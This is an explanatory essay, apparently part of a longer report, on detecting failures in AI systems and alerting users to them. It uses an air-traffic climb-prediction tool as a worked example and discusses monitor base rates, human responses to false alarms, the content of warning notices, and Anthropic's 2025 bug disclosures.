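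LPV-200, a type of approach, shows how these terms fit together. According to ESA, it guides an aircraft sideways and vertically until it is 200 feet above the runway, and the crew don't need to see the ground before then. The horizontal alert limit is 40 metres, according to the magazine Coordinates, and the vertical limit is 35 metres. The time to alert is six seconds. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* divides this into 5.2 seconds for the system to detect the problem and send the warning, and 0.8 seconds for the onboard equipment to display it. An aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute loses 70 feet in that time.

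The receiver cannot measure its true error, so it continuously calculates a protection level, a bound that the error should almost never exceed. If the vertical protection level rises to 38 metres, above the 35-metre limit, the receiver stops offering the approach, even though the true error may be only 3 metres. The crew then loses a function that was probably working. The dangerous case is a true error larger than the protection level, because the receiver's calculation does not reveal the problem. The six-second limit applies to this case. This design interrupts the function more often so that fewer errors go undetected.

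### What carries over to a learned model

Accuracy, continuity and availability are easy to apply to the climb tool. It can have an alert limit too, but the right limit varies between pairs of aircraft. In the earlier example, the tool predicted that the climbing aircraft would be 2,000 feet above the other after three minutes, and the controller needed 1,000. The prediction could therefore be up to 1,000 feet too high, or about 333 feet per minute, without leaving too small a gap. With a planned gap of 1,300 feet, the limit would be 100 feet per minute, which is smaller than the tool's ordinary error. The designer can choose a cautious fixed limit or have the software calculate one for each pair.

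The same geometry determines the time to alert. The aircraft was actually climbing at 1,500 feet per minute from 29,000 feet, so it would reach 32,000 feet, the last safe level below the other aircraft, in two minutes. If the controller and pilot together need 30 seconds to stop the climb, a notice must appear within 90 seconds.

Integrity is the hardest requirement to verify. ICAO's GPS standard, as reproduced in *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), allows at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of a large satellite range error with no alert within ten seconds. To show that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 hours (34 years) without any such error. They can manage with less testing because they understand where satellite errors come from (clocks, orbits and the atmosphere), and because ground stations at precisely known positions can measure the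 errors as they happen.

No comparable physics describes the errors of a neural network. EASA suggests estimating a model's error in service from its error on the development data plus a margin, the generalisation gap:

$$E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{in}} + \text{generalisation gap}$$

EASA points out that these errors are averages. A protection level has to hold for a particular aircraft at a particular moment, and we can infer little about the error on any one climb from a bound on the average over all climbs. EASA also acknowledges that connecting probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis remains difficult. Conventional safety assessment is not a ready substitute, since it usually assigns random failure rates only to hardware and relies on disciplined development to keep errors out of software.

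The climb tool does have one of satellite navigation's advantages, because radar shows within about a minute how fast an aircraft actually climbed. A hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy to show that a model misread a scan. Unless a failure leaves a trace in the inputs or the timing, no system can warn of it before the correct result is known, so a short time to alert is impossible for some AI systems.

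### Where the method falls short for AI

An FMEA covers only the failures that somebody thought of. *Planning for Mistakes* acknowledges that neither FMEA nor HAZOP guarantees a complete list, and learned models fail in ways that surprise their makers. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes FMEA as oriented toward comprehensive coverage rather than long chains of causes, but such chains are common in AI systems. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong, although no single part seems to have failed. A table with one row per broken part has no obvious place for this kind of failure.

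Parts can also fail together. Krastev notes that the predictor shares memory, disk and processors with the software around it, so a shortage that delays predictions is likely to slow the software meant to catch those delays. The analysis also assumes that consecutive wrong predictions for different flights "cannot occur", because testing would have revealed any design fault that caused them. That may hold for design faults, but a stale weather feed can make consecutive predictions wrong even if the model's design is sound.

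Failures confined to a small group of cases can disappear in the average. Suppose one aircraft type makes up 1% of climbs and the tool misses by more than 200 feet per minute on every one of them, while missing on 4% of the rest. The overall miss rate is

$$0.01 \times 100\% + 0.99 \times 4\% = 4.96\%$$

The tool meets its promised accuracy of 95%, so by its specification nothing has failed, but a controller handling that aircraft type gets a bad number every time. *Planning for Mistakes* gives a starker example, an obstacle detector that is right 99.99% of the time but always misses wheelchair users. EASA suggests looking for the regions of the operating conditions where errors are high and designing around them. For the climb tool, that could mean a separate accuracy promise and a separate row for each aircraft type. This works for groups that the data identify. Flight plans record the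 aircraft type, but camera images don't identify wheelchair users unless someone labels them.

Gradual drift is hard to record in an FMEA because each row describes an event, and drift has no moment at which anything breaks. Suppose the climb tool's errors follow a bell curve, and exactly the required 95% of its predictions are within 200 feet per minute of the truth. Airlines then slowly adopt gentler climbs to save fuel, which makes the predictions too high by another 10 feet per minute each month. The share within the limit falls to 94.9% after one month, 92.2% after five and 83.5% after ten, when about one prediction in six misses. Strictly, the tool has failed in the first month, when no controller could tell. EASA wants designers to choose in advance the metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods they will use to check that their assumptions still hold. Crossing a threshold can then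 be recorded as the event, though the threshold is a decision about how much error to tolerate rather than a fact about the model.

Finally, the table goes out of date. Pan and colleagues treat evidence of reliability as expiring whenever the model, its reference documents or its tools change, and *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* describes manual reassessment as impractical in systems that change quickly. A retrained climb model may depend more heavily on temperature than the old one, so a stale weather feed now makes predictions 800 feet per minute too high. If nobody repeats the test, the notice will still give 500 feet per minute, and a controller who follows it exactly will leave too little room.

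## Detecting a failure and deciding when to alert the user

A failure has to be detected before anyone can alert users to it, and users often don't report failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (March 2026), Potts and Sudhof examined 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024. Something went wrong in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those, the failure was "invisible", meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12%, the user complained, corrected the model or repeated the request, and in the other 9%, the user reacted to some problems but not others.

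An invisible failure can be one that the user noticed. Some users accepted a confident wrong answer, but the most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user stopped writing with the request unresolved. Some of those users presumably knew that the answer was no good. The format matters too, since 63% of the conversations had only one message, which left the user little chance to react. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%.

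The 79% is rough because AI models did the labelling. They first tagged each turn with signals such as "user expresses frustration" or "factual error". Claude Opus 4.6 then judged from a summary of the tags whether the conversation had failed. On a sample of 10,000, a second model given the same summaries agreed with it 94% of the time, but only 86% of the time when both models read the conversations instead. "Failure" is also broader here, including ordinary errors and misunderstood requests.

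Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. However, no user saw the new answers, so these failures were almost certain to count as invisible.

### What each monitor catches and misses

Designers need monitors when they can't rely on complaints to reveal failures. One type of monitor, an input check, looks for data unlike the model's training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a basic version in which the software scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. For the climb tool, this could catch an aircraft type missing from the training data, or an outside temperature of 70°C at 30,000 feet. It would miss a stale reading of minus 40°C from the dead sensor, because that temperature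 is normal at that height.

Images are harder to check than temperatures. Many methods use the model's internal features or its confidence, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither reliably shows whether an input is unfamiliar. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A score based on its internal features ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier had never needed to learn to tell dogs from cats. Confidence is also unreliable because a model can have low confidence on an ambiguous picture of something familiar and high confidence on something it has never seen. An unfamiliar input may also be harmless, as when a model trained on photographs correctly recognises a cartoon cat.

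An output plausibility check tests whether a result could be true. No airliner climbs at 15,000 feet per minute, so the software can reject that prediction without knowing what caused it. One bug that Anthropic found in 2025 occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the company has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such tests would not have caught the routing bug, which only made answers worse. Similarly, a climb rate that is 500 feet per minute too high usually looks as plausible as the right one.

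Comparison with a second source can expose a plausible error. The climb tool's software could compare each prediction with an older table of aircraft performance, and CISA and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, suggest training plant staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses. The comparison fails if both sources depend on the same dead sensor. A crude second source also hides errors. If 95% of the tool's predictions are within 200 feet per minute of the truth, and 95% of the table's are within 600, the two will ordinarily differ by up to

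$$\sqrt{200^2 + 600^2} \approx 632 \text{ feet per minute}$$

(This assumes independent errors that follow bell curves.) A fault of 500 feet per minute could easily pass for normal disagreement.

Drift statistics pool many results to find errors too small to see in one. Radar eventually shows how fast each aircraft climbed, so the software can average the tool's recent errors. With 95% of errors within 200 feet per minute, their standard deviation is about 102, and the average of *n* errors has a standard deviation of $102/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the monitor sounds an alarm when that average is three standard deviations from zero. A steady bias then has an even chance of setting it off after

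$$n = \left(\frac{3 \times 102}{\text{bias}}\right)^2 \text{ climbs}$$

which is about 9 climbs for a bias of 100 feet per minute and about 940 for a bias of 10. Faults that affect few results also take a long time to find.

Quality tests on language models can also miss failures. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations in 2025, and that Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes helped hide bugs. In April 2026, after weeks of testing had shown no harm, the company instructed Claude Code to keep its answers short. One test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

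Timing checks are simpler. The software compares the age of the data behind each result with a limit. The age of the result itself is not enough, because the tool may have made a prediction one second ago from a temperature reading that is three hours old. Checking the age of that reading would catch the dead sensor, unless the software that repeats the old value stamps it with the current time. A timing check cannot detect a wrong result that arrives promptly from fresh data.

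User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to monitor, and Anthropic says they allowed it to find the three changes behind the 2026 complaints. But they tend to be late and confusing. The 2025 routing bug affected at least one message from about 30% of Claude Code users while others saw normal performance, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

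Medicine is trying to collect such reports more systematically. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, August 2026) describes a new service from ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit that has taken reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. Clinicians can now report suspected AI errors for free and in confidence, including those they caught in time. ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with the sender, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it identifies a hazard. This could stop one hospital from repeating another's mistake, but a nurse who needs to know during a shift will have to be warned some other way.

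ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey is small and cannot show how often AI tools err, but it suggests that even people in these roles can be unsure whether they have seen an error.

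### What an alert means when failures are rare

A designer can combine monitors to catch more faults, but each one adds false alarms. False alarms can outnumber correct alerts even when a monitor is good.

Suppose the climb tool makes 10,000 predictions and 1% of them are faulty. A monitor catches 90% of the faulty predictions and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. That gives 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones, or 288 in total:

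$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{90}{90 + 198} \approx 31\%$$

The other 9,712 predictions carry no alert, and 10 of them are faulty:

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{no alert}) = \frac{10}{9{,}712} \approx 0.1\%$$

When a controller sees an alert, the prediction is therefore probably fine, but it is about 31 times as likely to be faulty as the average prediction. That is a good reason to check the radar or leave a wider gap, but not to stop using the tool. A prediction without an alert is about a tenth as likely to be faulty as average.

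The absence of an alert is reassuring only about the kinds of fault the monitor can detect. If the monitor cannot recognise a stale temperature, the controller can't conclude from the lack of an alert that the temperature is current. A crashed monitor also sends no alerts, so the tool should show when its monitor isn't running.

The 1% is also an average, and failures come in clusters. On a day when a fault has spoiled 20% of predictions, the same monitor's alerts are right 92% of the time, and 2.5% of the unflagged predictions are faulty. Several alerts in quick succession are therefore much stronger evidence of a failure than a single alert.

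Air traffic control alerts can also be mostly false when real conflicts are rare, even if the software detects conflicts accurately. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) analysed tests of the US conflict probe, which warns controllers up to 20 minutes ahead when two aircraft may come too close. The tests used recorded Washington traffic, with flights shifted in time to create conflicts. At its best across 30 configurations, the probe caught 91% of conflicts in good time and wrongly flagged only 3.5% of other encounters, yet no more than 20% of its alerts were valid. Those figures imply that roughly one encounter in a hundred was a conflict. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant operators to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

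Moving the threshold improves one of the two probabilities and worsens the other. The table assumes that the monitor's scores for good and faulty predictions follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold for an alert | Faults caught, of 100 | Good predictions flagged, of 9,900 | Total alerts | Alerts that are right | Unflagged predictions that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 72 | 30 | 102 | 71% | 0.28% |
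| Middle | 90 | 198 | 288 | 31% | 0.10% |
| Low | 98 | 990 | 1,088 | 9% | 0.02% |

Of these three thresholds, the middle one does the least harm if a missed fault is between about 9 and 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Below that range the high threshold is better, and above it the low one is. But this calculation assumes that each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, separate from the others. If false alarms also make controllers slower to act on the next alert, the low threshold catches fewer faults in practice than the calculation predicts.

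### Complying with alerts and relying on silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) describes two ways people can respond to a warning system. Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance is carrying on as normal when there is none. (This is narrower than reliance on an AI system's output.) An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), suggested that these might be separate kinds of trust. If so, false alarms should reduce compliance, and missed faults should reduce reliance.

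In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this on 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. One group had no help, and the other three had an aid that announced faults aloud over 80 trials, half of which contained a fault. One aid was perfect, another gave 32 false alarms but missed no faults, and the third missed 32 of the 40 faults but gave no false alarms.

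| Aid | Seconds to respond to a fault, all trials | Seconds to respond after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | No alarms |
| Perfect | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 | 1.69 |
| Many misses | 0.88 | 0.37 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They were also slower than students with no aid, and worse at telling faults from normal readings. Their tracking suffered even while the alarm was silent, although this aid never missed a fault, so they could safely have ignored the gauge. Misses did less damage. Students whose aid missed faults watched the gauge, which hurt their tracking, but they responded to alarms as fast as any other group.

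False alarms reduced both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, while misses reduced only reliance on silence. This is a reason not to set the threshold low just to be safe. In this experiment, 40 of the 72 alarms (56%) from the false-alarm-prone aid were correct, far more than the 31% in the climb example. However, each group had only about eight students, and faults occurred in half of all half-minute periods, which is more often than real faults do.

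Experienced air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar tracks around 497 real conflict alerts, of which 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft did not get too close more often. Controllers often acted before the alert came because they could already see the conflict developing on their radar. A stale temperature isn't visible in the same way, so the result is only weak reassurance about alerts for silent failures.

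Wickens and Dixon pooled 16 studies in 2007 to estimate how reliable an aid has to be before it helps. They found that aids that were right less than about 70% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%) were more likely to harm performance than improve it. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2012 with a different set of 12 studies and got 65%, with a much wider interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of those 12 studies, both from the same research group, found that an aid did any harm, and without them there would have been no break-even point to estimate.

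Even a precise break-even point would be little use for rare failures, because the estimate counts correct silence as a success. The monitor in the climb example is right about 98% of the time, although most of its alerts are false. A monitor that never gave an alert would be right 99% of the time. The estimate also depends on which silences are counted. Rein and colleagues calculated that the conflict probe was up to 96% reliable if they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly left alone, including pairs more than 20 miles apart, and at most 19% reliable if they counted none. Designers would learn more from the share of alerts that are right and the share of faults that the monitor misses.

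Later research has questioned whether the older findings apply to AI. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) examines how people judge misses and false alarms by an AI that looks for people on railway tracks. The paper's hypothesis was that people might mind misses more, because a false alarm may only delay the train. It also cites evidence that a detector's mistakes can make people perform worse without reducing their trust in it. A designer who asks users whether they still trust the alerts may therefore learn little about whether the alerts still work.

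All of these experiments concern warnings about something in the outside world, such as a gauge, an aircraft or a person on the track. A warning that an AI system's own output may be wrong is different because the user may have nothing to check it against. False alarms could be more damaging in that case, because users cannot easily learn which alerts were false, or less damaging, because users never notice the monitor's mistakes, and these studies do not show which is true.

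### Suspicion or confirmation

A designer can have the system alert the user as soon as something looks wrong, or wait until the system or its engineers have confirmed the failure. Waiting reduces false alarms but takes time. If an air traffic controller needs notice within 90 seconds, waiting a minute for radar to confirm an aircraft's slow climb leaves 30 seconds. If the limit were 45 seconds, the system would have to alert the controller before radar could confirm the climb.

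Confirming a failure before alerting the user makes more sense when responding to the alert is disruptive. A controller can leave a wider gap for a few minutes with little disruption, so a suspicion is enough to justify an alert. A hospital should make sure that the model misread the old scans before it recalls 400 patients for new ones. For responses between these extremes, the system can send an early notice of a possible fault, then a second notice that confirms or withdraws it. Without the second notice, the user would keep taking precautions indefinitely.

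Anthropic's *Model output quality*, a September 2025 notice on the company's status page, combined the two approaches. It confirmed that a bug had degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September, and said that the company was still monitoring reports about Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 users therefore learned of a suspected problem while the warning could still help them, whereas Sonnet 4 users got a confirmed account after the fix. Some users had complained in early August, and an early notice about those reports might have led programmers to test their code more carefully. But that notice might also have been wrong, since there are always some complaints about chatbots.

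### One result or the whole system

An alert can apply to a single result or to the whole system. If an aircraft's type is new to the climb tool, the tool should flag only that aircraft's prediction. If the weather feed stops, every prediction is suspect, and a single notice for the whole tool is better than 40 separate flags, which would overwhelm the controller with alerts about one fault.

The type of monitor limits this choice. Input and plausibility checks examine one result at a time, so they can identify which one to doubt. A drift statistic shows only that recent predictions have been too high on average, which supports a notice about the system or a group of aircraft. Several separate flags can also be evidence of a wider fault. The monitor in the example flags about 3 predictions in 100. If the flags are independent, chance alone would produce 10 or more in fewer than one in a thousand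 runs of 100 predictions. When that many appear, the software could replace the individual flags with one notice about the tool.

Alerts about one kind of failure may also reduce users' trust in the system's other results. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges while tracking a target. Each gauge had its own aid, one more reliable than the other. The data suggest that people did not judge the aids separately. If controllers behave the same way, repeated flags on one rare aircraft type could make them doubt sound predictions for all other types.

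### When to stay quiet

Some failures do not require an alert. If the main weather feed stops and an equally good one takes over within a second, the predictions are as accurate as before and the controller has nothing to do. A fault that shifts predictions by 10 feet per minute does not require an alert either, because the shift is tiny compared with the tool's ordinary error. Engineers still need a record of both failures, because there may be no other backup feed and the small shift may be growing.

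An alert can also be correct but unwelcome. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) distinguishes true false alarms from nuisance alerts, which are correct under the system's settings but continue after the controller has dealt with the problem because the software has not recognised the solution. A climb tool produces a nuisance alert if it repeats its warning after the controller has stopped the climb. Letting the user acknowledge the alert would stop the repetition, but a new or worsening fault should still be able to trigger another.

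Not alerting the controller is harder to justify when a failure is only assumed to be harmless. The software may have data showing that no other aircraft is within 20 miles, but not that the controller is about to send one there. EASA's HF-31 also makes no explicit exception for harmless failures, so a designer who follows it closely could list them on a status page and interrupt the controller only for failures that might change what the controller does.

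## Telling users that results may be wrong

When a system becomes inaccurate, its results stay on the screen and most of them look normal. An air traffic controller using the climb tool has to decide which predictions to keep using and whether to change any decisions already based on them. The notice has to include the facts needed for both choices, because the controller can't see them otherwise.

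### What the notice should contain

Suppose the tool's weather feed stops at 14:05, the air warms, and a monitor detects the problem at 14:20. The controller needs six things.

| Content | For the climb tool | Use to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Which results may be wrong | Predicted climb rates for all aircraft | Shows which numbers to doubt |
| Since when | 14:05 | Shows which earlier decisions need another look |
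| In which direction | Too high | Shows which plans the error endangers |
| By how much | Up to 500 feet per minute | Shows whether a planned gap is still wide enough |
| What is still sound | Radar heights and measured climb rates | Gives the controller something to use instead |
| What to do about results already used | Recheck climbs approved since 14:05 that are still under way | Catches a conflict while there is time to prevent it |

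The warning should give the time the fault began, not the time the monitor found it. If it gives only the detection time, 14:20, an air traffic controller has no reason to recheck a climb approved at 14:15, when the fault was already present.

The direction of an error is easy to leave out of a warning, but it can settle a decision by itself. Suppose an aircraft climbing through 29,000 feet will pass under another at 33,000 feet in three minutes and must stay at least 1,000 feet below it. The tool predicts a climb rate of 700 feet per minute, which would put the aircraft at 31,100 feet. If the fault only makes predictions too high, the aircraft will probably be lower than that and the plan is safe. If the prediction could be off by 500 feet per minute in either direction, the aircraft might reach 32,600 feet, only 400 feet below the other.

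The size of the error also matters. An error of 500 feet per minute adds up to 1,500 feet over three minutes. A controller who has planned a gap of 3,000 feet can subtract that and carry on, but a planned gap of 2,000 feet would become too small.

Engineers may not know all of this when they first alert users. If so, they should say what they don't know, because users who aren't told the size of an error may assume it is small.

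Some notices don't make clear whether results are wrong, late or missing. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of the company's developer service and a "potential issue" whose effect on users OpenAI was still checking. Eight minutes later the notice had no further details, so developers could not tell whether to check answers, wait for them or resend requests. A month later, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) used much the same heading for a rise in requests that returned errors. Users can't tell from such a heading whether they need to retry failed requests or check for worse answers. OpenAI may not have known more after eight minutes, but it could have told developers that answers might be wrong.

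### A rule for using or checking a result

A user should act on a result without checking it as long as

$$p \times C_{\text{error}} < C_{\text{check}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the result is wrong, $C_{\text{error}}$ is the extra cost of acting on a wrong result instead of catching it first, and $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of a check.

Suppose a programmer asks a language model for short pieces of code. Checking a piece takes 2 minutes, and a wrong piece adds 20 minutes of work if it gets into the program. If 2% of the pieces are wrong, skipping the check adds an average of 0.4 minutes per piece, so the programmer should use them unchecked. If a fault raises the error rate to 12%, skipping the check adds an average of 2.4 minutes, so checking is better. The two options take equal time at an error rate of 10%, so a fault that raised the rate only to 6% would not be a reason to start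 checking.

The provider can usually estimate *p* better than the user can, but only the user knows the costs. A notice that doesn't indicate how many results are wrong is therefore hard to act on. The user also needs the *p* for results like their own, which may be far from the average.

Even an alert that is usually false can justify a check. If only 31% of the monitor's alerts are right, as in the earlier example, a programmer who ignores one loses 6.2 minutes on average.

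The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only 80% of errors, a check at the 12% error rate saves 1.92 minutes on average but takes 2, so it is not quite worth doing. A faster check is worth doing at lower error rates. If the software could run a test that cut the check to 30 seconds, the break-even error rate would fall from 10% to 2.5%. Designers can therefore help users a lot by putting a quick check, such as each aircraft's measured climb rate, next to the notice.

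When most results are wrong, checking them is a waste of time. Suppose a programmer can check a piece of code in 2 minutes or write it by hand in 8. If the tool's error rate is *p*, checking each piece and rewriting the bad ones takes 2 + 8*p* minutes per piece on average. Above an error rate of 75%, ignoring the tool is quicker.

People apply the rule using their beliefs about accuracy and stakes rather than the true numbers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* draws on earlier models in which reliance depends on how accurate people think the system is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake. Their own accuracy matters because their judgment can be worse than the faulty tool. A controller whose own estimates are often off by 600 feet per minute gains little by substituting them for predictions that are at most 500 too high. The same paper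 suggests that people accept output unchecked when a task exceeds the time and attention they have. A controller who has two minutes for a check on a quiet shift may not have them on a busy one.

### When an error could be catastrophic

The risk of a rare disaster can make a check worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose a wrong result still usually loses 20 minutes, but one in 1,000 causes an accident that the organisation would do a million minutes of work to avoid. A wrong result then loses the equivalent of about 1,020 minutes on average, and the break-even error rate falls from 10% to 0.2%. At an error rate of 2%, where it was better to use the output unchecked before, skipping the check now loses 20.4 minutes on average, ten times as long as the check takes.

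This depends almost entirely on the "one in 1,000", which is likely to be a guess. If only one wrong result in 100,000 caused an accident, the average loss would be 30 minutes and the rule would again favour using the output at a 2% error rate. Users won't quickly learn the true accident rate from experience. Someone who consults the tool 40 times a day will get 292 wrong results a year and, at one accident per 1,000 wrong results, will have an accident about once every three and a half years.

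In such cases, it is safer to stop averaging and choose an action that works even in the worst case given in the notice. The controller in the first example stops the climb at 32,000 feet, which uses some extra fuel but keeps both aircraft safe whether or not the prediction was right. This requires the notice to give a believable worst case. If nobody knows how large the error could be, the controller should stop using the prediction and go back to the radar.

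### Flagging a result, widening it or withholding it

Software that suspects a prediction of 2,000 feet per minute can flag the number, replace it with a range such as 1,500 to 2,000, or remove it. (If the software knows that the prediction is exactly 500 too high, it should simply correct it.)

A flag is the natural choice when the software can detect a possible error but can't estimate its size. The information stays on the screen, and the user has to find a way to check it. Google PAIR's design guide *Set the right expectations* suggests that people may trust a flagged prediction less but use the product more in the long run, because they are less likely to overtrust it and then be disappointed. That seems plausible, though the guide offers it as advice rather than a finding.

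A range saves the user more work than a flag does. If the predicted climb rate is 1,500 to 2,000 feet per minute, the aircraft from the first example will be between 33,500 and 35,000 feet when it crosses the one at 33,000. The controller can see at once that the gap could be as small as 500 feet. But someone has to measure the error before the system can give such a range. A made-up range that is too narrow could be worse than a flag, because users could mistake it for a measured one. A range of 500 to 3,500 feet per minute would reflect the uncertainty but be too wide to help the controller much.

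Withholding results makes sense when most of them are wrong, or when a wrong one could be disastrous and the user has no time to check it. It also requires a good fallback, because the user is left without a result. Withholding can also discard useful information. If every predicted climb rate is 500 feet per minute too high, users can still tell which of two aircraft will climb faster.

Users also tend to dislike it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 general questions each, with prewritten answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw nine correct answers and nine false ones. Two groups saw two refusals, eight correct answers and eight false ones, and another two saw four refusals, seven correct answers and seven false ones. In each pair, one group got refusals without a reason, and the other was told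 either that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

On a five-point scale, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so the false answers had not fooled them completely. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 with four refusals was not statistically significant. The refusals did not significantly change participants' overall opinion of the system.

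The participants did not rate a system's answers as any more accurate when it sometimes declined to answer. They were right, because half of the answers it did give were false in every group. If a real system withheld its least reliable results, the rest would be more reliable on average, but users might not realise this unless the designer told them.

The participants also lost nothing by accepting a false answer, and the experiment measured ratings rather than decisions. It is therefore poor evidence that a controller would be better off with a wrong number than a blank, but better evidence that designers should not use satisfaction scores to choose between them. Nahar and colleagues similarly warn that models trained on such ratings may learn to guess instead of declining to answer.

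People with a strong need for definite answers rated systems that sometimes refused to answer lower than a system that always answered. They were also worse at telling correct answers from false ones, so withholding fewer answers to please them would expose them to more errors that they are less able than others to spot.

### Explanations that raise trust too far

Telling users the cause of a fault may make them less careful, although designers often include it in notices to make them more careful. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. That explanation raised their trust and reliance even when these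 were unwarranted.

A plausible reason can make a mistake look like an exception, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone recognise the next one. Similarly, a controller who sees "Temperature input fault" on the climb tool might feel reassured that somebody understands the problem and keep using predictions that are 500 feet per minute too high. EASA's HF-31 calls for the cause as well as the effect, and this result is a good reason never to give the cause alone.

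In a similar but more recent experiment with AI, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) asked 418 members of the public in the UK to judge an AI that examined photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. Each person saw 15 predictions, each with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the pixels that had most influenced the prediction. Four of the five groups first saw two example predictions, which were both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. One of the groups that saw one of each also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

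People who knew about the limitation trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples, by about 73 points to 67 on a 100-point scale. They also thought the AI was more accurate. The examples could explain the difference just as well as the limitation, so this may not repeat the 2003 result. The difference in trust between people who knew about the limitation and people who saw the same mix of examples without it was not statistically significant.

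It is also unclear whether the extra trust was a mistake. Ventura and colleagues compared trust with six measures of the AI's performance. On three of them, the limitation group and the no-example group differed in how closely their trust matched the AI's performance. People's trust showed no sign of becoming more accurate over the 15 cases, but they never saw the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

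Neither experiment tested a notice about a fault in progress. Together, they give designers reason to doubt that more disclosure automatically makes users more cautious, and reason to test a notice's content before relying on it.

### Claude's worse answers in August and September 2025

Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025 show how much users can miss when a notice omits some of these facts. After weeks of complaints, Anthropic began investigating in late August and eventually found that three bugs had overlapped.

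| Bug | What users saw | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers, often for the rest of a conversation | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September |
| Servers gave high probabilities to words that did not belong | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious mistakes in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
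| A compiler fault sometimes removed the most likely next word | Worse answers, though the same request might work the next time | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The routing bug lasted longest. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at its peak on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so a user who had received one bad answer was much more likely than average to receive another.

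Anthropic told users about the problems in stages. The early notice that Willison discussed concerned only Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The next notice, at 00:15 UTC on 9 September, was the first to cover the month-long problem with Sonnet 4. It came five weeks after the routing bug began and more than four days after Anthropic deployed the fix. On 12 September the company added Opus 3 to the affected models, so Opus 3 users who had checked the list three days earlier could have wrongly concluded that their results were unaffected. Anthropic published the full account on 17 September.

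The notice of 9 September listed the affected models and dates, described the share affected as "a small percentage" and mentioned that the effect had grown from 29 August. It did not give the actual share, describe what a bad answer looked like or suggest what users could do about work already done. The end date it gave for the routing bug, 4 September, was also doubtful. According to the later account, the fix did not finish reaching Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September. The rollout on Bedrock was still in progress when the company marked the incident as resolved.

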